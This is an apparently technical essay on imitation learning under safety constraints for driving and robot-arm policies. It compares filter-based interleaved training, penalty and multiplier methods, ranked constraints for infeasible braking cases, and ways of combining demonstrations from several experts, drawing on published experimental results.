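Suppose a small network drives two stretches of road, both with a speed limit of 1, and its speeds on the two stretches always differ by 0.2. After an imitation step, it drives at 1.1 on the first stretch and 1.3 on the second. The nearest legal speed is 1 on both stretches, but the network cannot output the same speed for both. With frozen targets, it settles at 0.9 and 1.1, which still breaks the limit on the second stretch. More safety steps don't help, because the target for the first stretch now pulls the speed back up.

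With recomputed targets, 0.9 is already safe, so its new target is 0.9 and it no longer changes the network. Only the second stretch still needs a correction, and the network settles at 0.8 and 1.0. The network can now output any safe action in each state instead of having to match a particular one.

Cao and Borrelli prove that, with recomputed targets, the network's actions approach the safe set in all training states as the number of safety steps grows. The proof assumes that each safety step moves the actions at least partly in the intended direction. They measure misalignment by $\kappa_S$, the sine of the angle between the change that safety requires and the change the network makes, and the proof needs $\kappa_S$ to stay below a fixed bound less than 1. A further result limits how far the policy can end up from the best safe imitation. It requires $\kappa+\kappa_S<1$, where $\kappa$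 is a similar error for the imitation step.

### A test where the best answer is known

The double integrator is the small planning problem from the previous section, in which a network plans 20 pushes on an object. The task is to bring the object to rest at position 14, at the edge of the limits used in training, so the cost function and the constraint conflict in most states. Because the problem is simple, Cao and Borrelli could compute the best safe plan exactly and measure how far each network's plan was from it. They trained on 2,000 fixed states, with three runs from different random seeds.

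The penalty runs varied $\lambda$, and the interleaved runs varied the safety budget $c$. Round $t$ of an interleaved run had $c\ln(t+2)$ safety steps, rounded up, which came to 6, 11 or 22 in the last of the 200 rounds, depending on $c$.

| Procedure | Gradient steps | Distance from best safe plan | Episodes breaking the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety loss | 12,000 | 4.24 | 58% |
| Penalty, $\lambda=10$ | 4,000 | 0.39 | 49% |
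| Penalty, $\lambda=30$ | 4,000 | 0.16 | 24% |
| Penalty, $\lambda=100$ | 4,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Penalty, $\lambda=300$ | 4,000 | 0.13 | 2% |
| Penalty, $\lambda=1000$ | 4,000 | 0.19 | 1% |
| Interleaving, $c=1$ | 1,200 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Interleaving, $c=2$ | 2,000 | 0.15 | 1% |
| Interleaving, $c=4$ | 3,800 | 0.14 | 0% |

Interleaving was safe or nearly safe at every budget, while the penalty needed a weight of at least 300. At a weight of 300, the penalty did about as well as interleaving but took more gradient steps. Interleaving's practical advantage here is that its budget hardly needs tuning.

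These runs used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. The gap was wider with plain gradient descent, which the theory assumes. The penalty runs stalled at distances between 0.5 and 1.1, while interleaving reached 0.41, 0.24 and 0.16 as the budget grew.

In the main test, the plan that ignores the constraint was unsafe in about 70% of the training states, which favors interleaving. Cao and Borrelli also tried a variant in which the network outputs a single action and imitates a simple controller that needs correcting in only 1.5% of states. In this variant, over 93% of the change made by the safety steps was in states that needed no correction, and extra safety steps no longer brought the policy closer to the best safe one. Demonstrations from mostly careful drivers would resemble this variant more than the main test.

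### The racing test

The racing test used a simulated car on an L-shaped track. The expert was a program that repeatedly planned a short way ahead and drove very close to the limit. An episode counted as a violation if the car strayed more than 0.55 metres from the centre line or pointed more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction. The expert had violations in 31 of 120 episodes.

The policies were networks with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained for 300 epochs with DAgger. The expert's share of the control was $0.99^t$ in epoch $t$, so it fell to half after 69 epochs and to about 5% by the end. The dataset held up to 40,000 samples.

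The filter accepted an action if braking and steering back to the centre line afterwards would keep the car on the track for the next 15 time steps, with a 2-centimetre margin. It searched 57 candidates for the nearest acceptable action.

Each finished policy drove without the filter for up to 12 laps from each of 120 starting positions. Most procedures had three seeds, and the main ones had six. Unless the table gives another value, $\lambda$ was 10 for both the penalty and interleaving.

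| Procedure | Violating episodes | Share | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31/120 | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with the filter switched on | 0/120 | 0% | 5.219 |
| Plain cloning | 55/360 | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Cloning filtered demonstrations | 24/360 | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Penalty, best weight ($\lambda=0.1$) | 21/360 | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Penalty | 149/720 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Penalty, as many steps as interleaving | 41/720 | 5.7% | 5.192 |
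| Penalty, step size divided by $1+\lambda$ | 271/360 | 75.3% | 5.336 |
| Dual ascent, ending at $\lambda\approx4.4$ | 56/360 | 15.6% | 5.201 |
| Dual ascent, ending at $\lambda\approx19$ | 46/360 | 12.8% | 5.178 |
| Interleaving, one safety step | 84/720 | 11.7% | 5.142 |
| Interleaving, growing budget, frozen targets | 44/720 | 6.1% | 5.142 |
| Interleaving, seven safety steps | 9/360 | 2.5% | 5.150 |
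| Interleaving, growing budget, recomputed targets | 7/720 | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The full interleaved procedure had about one violation per 1,200 laps and was as fast as plain cloning. Recomputing the targets reduced violations from 6.1% to 1.0%. Growing the budget mattered less, since a constant budget of seven steps did almost as well. For comparison, *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) reports that, on other control tasks, learned policies without a filter had violations in 0.6 to 7.0% of episodes.

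Interleaving calls the filter up to eight times per batch, so part of its advantage could come from extra computation. Penalty runs with the same number of steps still had almost six times as many violations as interleaving (exact test on the seeds, $p=0.0087$), but they used $\lambda=10$, a poor weight for the penalty. A fairer comparison would give the penalty the extra steps at its best weight of 0.1, but nobody ran it. The two procedures also used different optimisers for the safety loss, Adam for the penalty and plain gradient descent for interleaving.

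The study had an explicit safety constraint, but its only expert was a program. It therefore provides no evidence about which procedure works best when several people demonstrate the task and disagree.

### Why safe labels did not give a safe policy

The filter removed every violation when it corrected the expert's driving directly. A network trained to clone the corrected actions still violated the constraint in 6.7% of episodes. The network reproduces those actions only approximately, and the squared-error loss penalizes an error towards the wall the same as an equally large error away from it.

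Filtering makes this worse in one respect, because it moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, which lies exactly on the boundary. If the filter lowers a speed of 1.4 to the limit of 1 and the network then errs by 0.02 in either direction, half of its errors break the limit. Interleaving checks the network's own output, so it can correct such errors. It can also correct actions in states for which no demonstration exists, because computing a training target requires only a state and a filter.

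*ActSafeGuard* (2026) found the same problem in robot arms. The test set the position limits at the smallest and largest values in the training data, so every demonstration was safe by definition. After training on those demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used robot model, stayed within the limits on 84% of steps when lifting a pot but only 20% when placing a shoe. A second model stayed within them on 15% and 6% of steps. These limits are unusually tight, since any position outside the range of the training data counts as a violation, and the figures don't measure real danger. They do show that training on safe demonstrations is not enough to keep a model within the limits. The test did not examine disagreement between demonstrators.

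Another option is to correct the expert instead of its recordings. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) recommends applying the filter's constraint to the planner that produces the demonstrations, so the network never trains on an action the filter would reject. The design still adds safety terms to the loss, and its guarantee comes from a filter in the network's last layer rather than from the safe demonstrations.

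### Why a larger penalty weight made violations rise

On the double integrator, a larger $\lambda$ meant fewer violations. In racing, the penalty was safest at 0.1 and got worse above it:

| $\lambda$ | Penalty: violations | Penalty: lap time (s) | Interleaving: violations | Interleaving: lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 5.149 | 8.1% | 5.139 |
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 5.136 | 13.9% | 5.146 |
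| 1 | 11.7% | 5.159 | 16.1% | 5.151 |
| 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 | 1.0% | 5.139 |
| 100 | 18.9% | 5.203 | 1.7% | 5.137 |

Some of the rise in the violation rate is noise. At $\lambda=10$, the six seeds trained with the penalty had 8, 12, 13, 18, 25 and 73 violating episodes out of 120 each. Without the worst seed, the rate would be 12.7%, still more than twice the rate at $\lambda=0.1$.

Cao and Borrelli did not isolate the cause, but a likely explanation is that the penalty weakened imitation. Because Adam rescales its updates, multiplying the safety loss by ten mostly reduces imitation's share of each update rather than making the update ten times as large. Laps became slower as $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 10, which is consistent with less accurate imitation. On a track where small steering errors cause crashes, a less accurate policy violates the constraint more often, even with a strong penalty.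 Taking more training steps at the same weight cut violations from 20.7% to 5.7%, as one would expect if the policy had been undertrained.

This also helps explain the weak results of dual ascent. It raised $\lambda$ in response to the remaining distance from safety and ended at 4.4 or 19, inside the range where fixed weights did badly. Raising the weight in response to violations is counterproductive when a higher weight makes driving less safe.

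In interleaving, $\lambda$ scales the size of the safety steps. At 0.1 and 1, the steps were too small to complete the corrections within 300 epochs, and interleaving did worse than the penalty. At 10 and above, it worked well. Cao and Borrelli say $\lambda$ only needs to be large enough, which fits their results, but a designer still has to find a large enough value for each new task.

The penalty performed better in their earlier racing study. With $\lambda=10$ and a penalty based on a learned estimate of safety, Cao and colleagues' policy learned to drive 50 laps without a violation in fewer epochs than plain cloning. When the policy drove from camera images, with $\lambda=1$, it reached 50 laps within 80 epochs, while plain cloning never got past 10. However, they tested from a single starting position and stopped training when performance peaked. The later study tested 120 starting positions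 after a fixed 300 epochs, which is a harder and more realistic test because a designer cannot count on stopping at the peak.

### Where the gain came from

Cao and Borrelli acknowledge that the theory does not explain the racing result. The filter changed the action in only 6 to 7.5% of the states used for the safety steps, and 88 to 95% of the resulting change fell on states that were already safe. That puts $\kappa_S$ at about 0.94 or higher, and the condition $\kappa+\kappa_S<1$ fails.

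They then examined the data instead. With DAgger, the policy's own driving determines which states enter the dataset. They took the final dataset from an interleaved run with seven safety steps and trained a new network on it by plain cloning, without safety steps. Across three seeds, the new network violated the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, close to the 9 of 360 for the interleaved policies. A new network trained on the dataset from a plain-cloning run violated them in 110 of 360.

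So most of the improvement was already in the data. The safety steps are largest early in training, when the dataset is forming. They keep the car out of some states where this expert would act unsafely, which makes the expert's answers safer to copy.

The comparison is rough because retraining itself adds a lot of variation. Retraining on the plain-cloning data with the same procedure raised the violations from 55 to 110. Cao and Borrelli also did not retrain on the data from the penalty runs, so it is unclear whether the penalty failed because those runs collected worse data.

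This finding matters more than the ranking for learning from people, because human drivers can't answer thousands of questions in each of 300 epochs as a program can. If a team has only a fixed set of recordings, the safety steps cannot change which states it contains, so the racing result gives little reason to expect a similar gain.

### How the ranking holds up elsewhere

In other studies too, a fixed penalty often reduced violations without eliminating them. *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function* (Yang, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) added a weighted safety term to a method that infers a reward from demonstrations. The collision rate fell from 0.58 to 0.49 for a simulated car among 8 moving obstacles, from 1.00 to 0.80 among 16, and from 0.61 to 0.31 for a drone among 32. Success rates hardly changed. The method assumes that the demonstrations are safe, and the tests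 did not examine disagreement between experts.

Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, correct updates to the network's parameters rather than the network's actions. Training starts from a controller known to be safe. Each update is tested on a set of safety-critical situations and, if it fails, replaced with a nearby update that passes. In a control test on a double integrator, with one synthetic expert designed to be harmful, the policy moved towards the expert's behaviour but stayed safe wherever the original controller had been safe. In a separate curve-fitting test, training with a fixed penalty still broke the limit. This evidence is weak because the reported run used a penalty proportional to the excess with a weight of 1, and a larger weight might have met the limit exactly.

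The case for dual ascent is stronger outside racing. Dual ascent met the target in most of the runs that Ramirez and colleagues tried on their classification task, and they list large-scale uses, including fairness across 100 subgroups and safety thresholds for language models. Racing is harder in that the policy's actions also change the data it will learn from next.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against relying on separate steps, although it compared similar procedures in reinforcement learning, with a reward instead of an expert. On the paper's own double integrator, a method that alternates between improving the reward and reducing the constraint violation still crossed the safety boundary. Dual ascent was unstable and varied widely between seeds, and a fixed penalty traded safety against reward. All three methods also had violations on a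 simulated car task. Separate steps were in use before Cao and Borrelli's work. For example, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) projects back onto the constraint after each reward improvement.

Zhang and colleagues' method had no violations on either of these tasks from starting states where safety was possible. On a harder task, in which a simulated humanoid walked near protected areas, 99.95% of episodes were safe. However, the method keeps a learned filter on while the system runs. Their alternating method also differs from interleaving in its safety updates, which are meant to lower a learned estimate of future harm, whereas Cao and Borrelli's updates move each action towards a specific action that a filter has already checked.

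## What should the policy do when the constraints cannot all be met?

The procedures in the racing test all relied on a filter that could find a safe action. Sometimes no safe action exists because two limits contradict each other.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead. Stopping from speed $v$ within distance $d$ takes a steady deceleration of at least $v^2/2d$, which here is $100/16 = 6.25$ m/s². But the designer has limited braking to 4 m/s² for the passengers' comfort, so no braking rate meets both constraints. If the car brakes at the comfort limit, it needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

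At 8 m/s, the car could have stopped in time within the comfort limit. A designer can therefore make such conflicts rarer by slowing the car wherever a pedestrian might be hidden. Some pedestrians will still step out too close to the car, so the policy needs a response for those cases. Andrews and colleagues point out that removing emergency stops from the training data is not a solution, because those recordings show what experts do in the most critical situations.

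### Multipliers that never stop growing

Suppose the experts brake at 3 m/s² on average, so the imitation loss for a braking rate $b$ is $\tfrac12(b-3)^2$. Each limit gets its own Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda_{\text{ped}}$ for the pedestrian and $\lambda_{\text{com}}$ for comfort. The best response to a given pair is $b = 3+\lambda_{\text{ped}}-\lambda_{\text{com}}$. With a step size of 0.5, ordinary multiplier updates go like this:

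| Round | Braking $b$ | New $\lambda_{\text{ped}}$ | New $\lambda_{\text{com}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.63 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 2.44 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 5.13 | 3.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 5.13 | 3.56 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 5.13 | 57.6 | 55.4 |

The braking rate settles halfway between the two limits, but both multipliers keep rising by 0.56 per round. They can't settle because at least one limit is always violated.

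The growth causes problems in a real training run. After 1,000 rounds, $\lambda_{\text{ped}}$ is about 564, so a 1% error in estimating its effect would change the braking rate by 5.6 m/s². The step size also matters more than before. With a step size of 1.5, the braking rate goes from 3 to 7.9 m/s², then to −0.4 (the car accelerates towards the pedestrian), then to 15.4.

Capping the multipliers can make the policy satisfy the wrong constraint. With both capped at 50, $\lambda_{\text{ped}}$ reaches the cap first and stops there, while $\lambda_{\text{com}}$ keeps rising until it reaches 49. The car then brakes at exactly 4 m/s² and hits the pedestrian.

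Guarantees for multiplier updates usually don't cover the case where the constraints cannot all be met. For example, the guarantee in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a study of multi-agent reinforcement learning, assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin.

### The augmented Lagrangian method

The augmented Lagrangian method combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. If $f$ is the imitation loss and each constraint has the form $c_i(x)\le 0$, every round minimises

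$$f(x)+\sum_i \frac{1}{2\gamma}\max\big(0,\;\lambda_i+\gamma\,c_i(x)\big)^2$$

and then applies the ordinary multiplier update with $\gamma$ as the step size. The penalty parameter $\gamma$ therefore controls the multipliers as well as the squared penalty. In the earlier speed example, a squared penalty with a weight of 9 left the policy at 1.01 times the limit for good. With $\gamma = 9$, the augmented method gives 1.01 in the first round, 1.001 in the second and 1.0001 in the third, because the multiplier makes up what the penalty leaves over.

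The method also behaves predictably when the constraints contradict each other. Dai and Zhang (2021), in *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization*, proved for a class of convex problems that the violation approaches its smallest possible value, although the multipliers grow without bound. Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, extended the result under milder conditions and showed that the method converges to the nearest feasible problem. The solution to that problem has the lowest loss among the choices that minimise the sum of squared violations.

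In the braking example, $\gamma = 1$ gives rates of 4.42, 4.89, 5.05 and 5.10, which approach 5.125. Convergence is even faster with $\gamma = 1.5$, the value at which ordinary updates broke down. Each multiplier's growth per round approaches $\gamma$ times the remaining violation, which is 1.125 for both limits here. If the multipliers grow steadily while the violations stop changing, that is therefore a sign that the limits conflict, and a designer can use the growth to estimate by how much.

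However, the nearest feasible problem can be a bad one to solve. Braking at 5.125 m/s², the car exceeds the comfort limit and still hits the pedestrian at 4.2 m/s. Which problem is nearest also depends on how the designer writes the constraints, as Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor illustrate with linear constraints. If the designer measures the pedestrian constraint by how many metres too far the car travels, instead of by the shortfall in braking, the method settles at about 5.57 m/s². If the distance is in centimetres, it settles at 6.2499 m/s², which practically avoids the collision, although the choice of units shouldn't affect whether the car hits somebody.

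### Putting the pedestrian first

Andrews and colleagues explicitly rank the two constraints by importance. They give them separate penalty parameters, $\gamma_{\text{ped}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{com}}$, and shrink the ratio $\gamma_{\text{com}}/\gamma_{\text{ped}}$ towards zero during training. In their experiment, $\gamma_{\text{ped}}$ stays at 15 while $\gamma_{\text{com}}$ is $5/n$ in round $n$.

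With those values, the braking rate in the example is 5.56 after one round, 6.11 after five and 6.20 after fifteen. It approaches 6.25, the gentlest braking that avoids hitting the pedestrian. After fifteen rounds the car would still overshoot by about 6 centimetres, so a designer needs to add a safety margin to the distance.

They prove that the method converges to a policy chosen in three stages:

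1. Keep only the policies that satisfy the important constraint.
2. Of those, keep the ones that violate the lesser constraint least.
3. Of those, choose the one with the lowest imitation loss.

If both constraints can be met, the ranking has no effect and the problem is the same as the original one. For example, with the pedestrian 15 metres away, any braking rate between 3.33 and 4 meets both limits, and the policy brakes at 3.33, the allowed rate closest to the experts' 3.

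The proof assumes convexity, which does not hold for neural networks. The penalty parameters may shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as with $5/n$ but not $5/n^2$. It must also be possible to meet the important constraint on its own. Stopping for a pedestrian 5 metres away would require braking at 10 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. According to Andrews and colleagues, the method would then first minimise the violation of the pedestrian constraint, which here means braking as hard as the car can.

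Other studies also support ranking the constraints. In the driving tests of *PoSafeNet* (2026), controllers that imposed every constraint without ranking them either collided often or became unstable near obstacles, while the ranked controller completed every run without a collision. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated car on recorded data, reducing crashes and speeding one at a time before maximising a reward. A weighted sum produced no satisfactory policy at any of the four crash weights tried, which ranged from 10 to 5,000 times the weight on speeding. But the ranked policy met both limits, so the constraints did not really contradict each other, and the test did not include an imitation loss.

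### The pedestrian-braking experiment

Andrews and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that drives around a stadium-shaped track. In some runs a pedestrian appears at a crosswalk and stays visible for three seconds. The expert is a steering program with random noise added to its controls. When it detects the pedestrian, it stops steering and brakes at a constant rate, drawn from the range 2.0 to 3.0, until the car has nearly stopped.

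The policy is a neural network trained on 1,000 recorded runs. Its inputs are the car's position, heading and speed, and whether a pedestrian is visible. The less important constraint limits total acceleration, including cornering, to 2.5. The more important one requires braking at a rate of at least $v^2/2d$ whenever a pedestrian is visible, with a margin built into $d$. Each trained policy drove 2,000 test runs.

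| Driver | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Policy with the acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Policy with both constraints at the same level | 14% |
| Policy with the pedestrian constraint ranked first | 0% |

Adding only the acceleration limit made the policy more dangerous than its expert. The limit of 2.5 lies in the middle of the expert's braking range, so it rules out the harder stops and leaves the weaker ones unchanged. For example, a car moving at 1.9 with 0.65 of free road needs to brake at 2.78. The expert avoids the collision whenever it draws a higher rate, but the limited policy never can. The limit would be reasonable on an ordinary lap, but in an emergency it removes the actions that would avoid hitting the pedestrian.

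With both constraints at the same level, the policy violated each less than the expert did but fully satisfied neither. This matches the theory, since a policy that compromises between enough braking and too little still brakes too little.

The hierarchical policy is a large improvement, and 2,000 runs without a collision suggest a true collision rate below about 0.15% for that policy on that track. Two missing comparisons make the result harder to interpret. Andrews and colleagues did not train a policy on imitation alone, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 18% to 31% comes from the acceleration limit and how much from imperfect copying. They also did not train a policy with only the pedestrian constraint. Such a policy might also have avoided every collision, in which case the ranking made the driving gentler but did not reduce accidents.

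The study had explicit safety constraints, but its only expert was a script. Braking varied because of random noise, not because people had different ideas of safe driving.

### Who sets the order

The algorithm follows whatever order it is given. When Yang and colleagues ranked speeding above crashes, their method reduced speeding first just as readily.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the approach of the self-driving company nuTonomy, which uses a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it. No situation counts as infeasible, because a car about to crash still has to choose the least bad outcome. A speed rule therefore measures how long the car speeds, not just whether it does, and a collision rule can measure the energy transferred to human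 bodies.

Ideally, they write, the priorities would come from "nation-wide regulations based on public discourse". Developers would then settle whatever the regulations leave open. I suspect developers would make many of the decisions in practice, because many conflicts look too minor for a regulator to address. For instance, if a car can't both stay in its lane and keep its distance from an obstacle, the order of priorities determines whether it crosses the line or passes close to the obstacle.

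Some priority orders also raise ethical questions. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. If avoiding collisions for which it is at fault takes priority over avoiding other collisions, the car hits the obstacle. That may well be the less harmful choice here, but the same rule protects the manufacturer from liability even when it leads to more harm.

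Rules can also remain unranked. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes rules that are equally important from rules that are not comparable. A training objective must handle both. If a designer puts them on the same level of an augmented Lagrangian, the compromise again depends on the choice of units.

The drawback of a strict order is that even the smallest improvement on the first constraint outweighs any violation of the second. This matters on a bus with standing passengers, where the braking limit prevents injuries as well as discomfort. *BAP-SRL* (2026) argues that priorities at busy intersections should change with the situation. Changing priorities would suit the bus better, but a regulator or the public would find the order harder to check.

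### Limits taken from several experts

Learning from several experts can make conflicting constraints more likely, even if all the experts drive safely. Suppose two drivers can both stop within 8 metres at a crossing. The first approaches at 8 m/s and never brakes harder than 4 m/s². The second brakes at up to 6.25 m/s² but never drops below 10 m/s in moving traffic, for fear of being hit from behind. If a designer infers limits from the recordings and adopts all of them, the car must travel at 10 m/s or more, brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop within 8 metres. This is the impossible problem from the start of this section, which neither driver ever faced.

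Ranking the stopping distance first keeps the pedestrian safe. If the other two limits are ranked equally and measured in metres and seconds, the nearest solution is to approach at about 8.9 m/s and brake at about 5.0 m/s². This breaks one limit from each driver, whereas copying either driver entirely would break only one limit, because each driver's speed and braking together already meet the stopping distance.

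Andrews and colleagues suggest that learning constraints from demonstrations may make infeasibility more likely, but did not test this. Their constraints came from the designers, and their ranking has only two levels. Extending the ranking to many experts would require deciding whose limits to relax, or keeping each expert's limits together as a set.

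## What happens when experts do the same task differently?

Two drivers pass an obstacle in the middle of a wide road. One passes a metre to the left of its centre, at position −1, and the other a metre to the right, at +1. A car that passes within half a metre of the centre hits the obstacle, so both drivers clear it by half a metre. A policy trained on both drivers' data with squared error steers to the average, 0, and hits the obstacle.

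If $x$ is the position at which the car passes and the drivers have equal weights, the imitation loss is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(x+1)^2+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(x-1)^2=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12 .$$

The crash has a loss of 0.5, while driving exactly like either expert has a loss of 1. Adding the constraint $|x|\ge 0.5$ rules out the crash, but the best remaining positions are −0.5 and +0.5, with a loss of 0.625. Neither expert drove there, and any steering error towards the centre causes a collision. A stricter limit of 0.8 would move the car to ±0.8, but the designer would then be setting the whole safety margin, and the margin that both experts kept would have no effect on the result.

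Averaging fails here because the safe positions form two separate pieces. When the safe actions in a state form a single interval, or more generally a convex set, the average of several safe actions is also safe. Cao and Borrelli's guarantees assume a convex set too, so they don't cover the obstacle. Robot arms often face the same problem. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) gives the example of a target that the hand can reach with two unconnected sets of joint angles. (Averaging can also happen inside a network whose parameters several agents share, which a later section covers.)

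### Four ways to combine experts

Suppose the car starts in line with the obstacle, five steps before reaching it. At each step, the left driver moves 0.2 metres to the left and the right driver 0.2 metres to the right, wherever the car is. A designer could combine them in four ways:

- **One expert per trip.** Draw an expert at the start, with probability $w_k$ for expert $k$, and follow that expert to the end.
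- **Visit-weighted cloning.** Clone a stochastic policy from the pooled recordings. In each state, it copies each expert in proportion to how often that expert's recordings visit the state.
- **Redrawing at every step.** Draw a new expert at each step, always with the same probabilities $w_k$.
- **Averaging.** Take the weighted average of the experts' actions at each step.

With equal weights, the results are very different:

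| Method | Trips that end in a collision | Expected cost equals the experts' weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per trip | 0% | Always |
| Visit-weighted cloning | 0% | Always |
| Redrawing at every step | 62.5% | Not in general |
| Averaging | 100% | Not in general |

Visit-weighted cloning makes only one random choice, at the start. After a step to the left, the car is in a state that only the left driver visits, so the policy keeps going left. If the policy instead makes a new random choice at every step, the car can go left on one step and right on the next. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of five steps, 20 contain three steps one way and two the other, which leaves the car 0.2 metres from the centre.

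Each driver's habit is safe only if the car sticks to it. Switching between drivers would also be safe if every driver's action were safe in every state, including states that only the other drivers reach. Recordings rarely show whether this is true, because people seldom take over each other's half-finished manoeuvres.

Visit-weighted cloning also depends on the network telling nearby states apart. If it cannot distinguish 0.2 metres left of centre from 0.2 metres right, and so chooses either direction with equal probability until the car is further out, the car hits the obstacle on 25% of trips. A policy cloned from limited data can behave partly like one that redraws at every step, even though its training objective is sound.

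### Why two of the methods preserve the average cost

A policy's expected cost $C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ is linear in its occupancy measure when costs are fixed. So if the combined policy's occupancy measure is $\bar\rho=\sum_k w_k\rho_k$, where $\rho_k$ is expert $k$'s occupancy measure, its expected cost is $\sum_k w_k C(\pi_k)$.

Drawing one expert per trip gives $\bar\rho$. Each trip belongs to expert $k$ with probability $w_k$, so the chance of seeing a given state and action at a given step is the weighted average of the experts' chances.

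Visit-weighted cloning needs one more step. Write $\rho_k(s)$ for $\sum_a\rho_k(s,a)$, expert $k$'s total discounted visits to state $s$. The cloned policy is

$$\bar\pi(a|s)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\rho_k(s,a)}{\sum_k w_k\,\rho_k(s)} .$$

Every visit to a state is either the start of a trip or follows from an earlier state and action, so each expert's visits satisfy

$$\rho_k(s)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\rho_k(s',a'),$$

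where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the probabilities of moving between states. The weights sum to 1, so $\bar\rho$ satisfies the same equation. For a given policy and $\gamma<1$, the equation has only one solution. Since $\bar\pi$ divides the visits to each state among actions exactly as $\bar\rho$ does, $\bar\rho$ must be its occupancy measure.

The argument makes four assumptions:

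- All the experts face the same environment and the same distribution of starting states.
- The state contains everything that affects what happens next and what it costs.
- The total cost is a sum of costs for single steps.
- The copy is exact.

The first assumption often fails in practice. If the careful driver was recorded only on quiet roads, both that driver's cost and the policy's may be much higher on busy roads.

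Redrawing and averaging produce a different occupancy measure and visit states that no expert reaches, so their cost can be higher or lower than the experts' average. For example, it can be lower when one driver hugs the left edge of the lane and another hugs the right, because averaging keeps the car in the middle.

Two policies with the same expected cost can differ in how likely they are to break a rule on a given trip, so a guarantee about expected cost does not carry over to a chance constraint. Suppose one driver cuts the corner at both of two bends, the other cuts neither, and each cut has a cost of 1. The two drive identically between the bends. Drawing one expert per trip gives two violations on half of the trips and none on the rest. Visit-weighted cloning chooses independently at each bend, because the state at the second doesn't show what happened at the first. Both methods have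 an expected cost of 1, but cloning cuts at least one corner on 75% of trips instead of 50%.

### How the average hides a bad expert

Let the cost be 1 for a trip with a collision and 0 otherwise. One driver has an expected cost of 0.02 and another 0.10. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a perfect copy of the pool has an expected cost of

$$0.7\times0.02+0.3\times0.10=0.044 .$$

This policy stays within a budget of 0.05, although the second driver exceeds that budget by a factor of two and causes about two thirds of the collisions. The constraint therefore has no effect on training, and the policy fully copies the second driver's habits.

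In a larger pool, one driver can be much worse than the rest without raising the average much. With equal weights, nine drivers at 0.02 and one at 0.30 average 0.048. Adding careful drivers lowers the average further but doesn't change how the tenth one drives. If that driver is the only one who uses a certain narrow street, visit-weighted cloning copies only that driver there, however small the driver's overall weight.

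A simple remedy is to apply the budget to each expert before pooling the demonstrations, and to exclude or correct anyone who exceeds it. This assumes that one budget suits everyone, but drivers may follow different safety limits, as the next section discusses.

### Differences in style and differences in skill

The driver who passes on the left and the one who passes on the right differ in style, while a driver who wobbles past at a different distance each time is less skilled than either. It makes sense to give the clumsy driver's demonstrations less weight, but there is no reason to do the same to the other two drivers' demonstrations, which only need to be kept from blending.

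Recordings from people usually contain both kinds of difference. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared 200 demonstrations from one experienced robot-arm operator with 300 from six operators (50 each). Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. In one simulated task, the arm had to put a square nut on a rod. The memory in the last column is a recurrent network that takes recent observations into account.

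| Demonstrations of the nut task | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 300 from all six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 100 from the two best of the six | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 from the two weakest | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 200 from the two best and the two weakest | 46.7% | 73.3% |

The six-operator dataset produced less successful policies despite having 50% more demonstrations. Adding the weakest operators' demonstrations to those of the best operators hurt plain cloning but helped cloning with memory. This is probably because recent movements show which approach the arm is following, so a policy with memory can stick to it. The study used several human experts with real differences between them, but it had no explicit safety constraint.

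One of its diagnostic datasets allows a rough check on linearity, because expected success, like expected cost, is an average. A single operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, putting a can in a bin in one and deliberately throwing it outside in the other. A policy that copied the operator exactly would succeed half the time. Plain cloning scored 64% and cloning with memory 70%, but each figure is the best of 40 evaluations during training, with 50 episodes per evaluation. If the true rate were 50% throughout, the best of 40 independent evaluations would reach about 65% by luck. The success rates in the table were selected the same way, so they are also somewhat inflated.

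In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022), Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues used some of the same recordings to show that style matters even among skilled people. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations of the nut task from one experienced operator succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding 50 more from the same operator raised this to 54.3%, but adding 50 from a different experienced operator instead raised it only to 40.3%. Adding 50 from one of the adequate operators lowered it to 27.3%.

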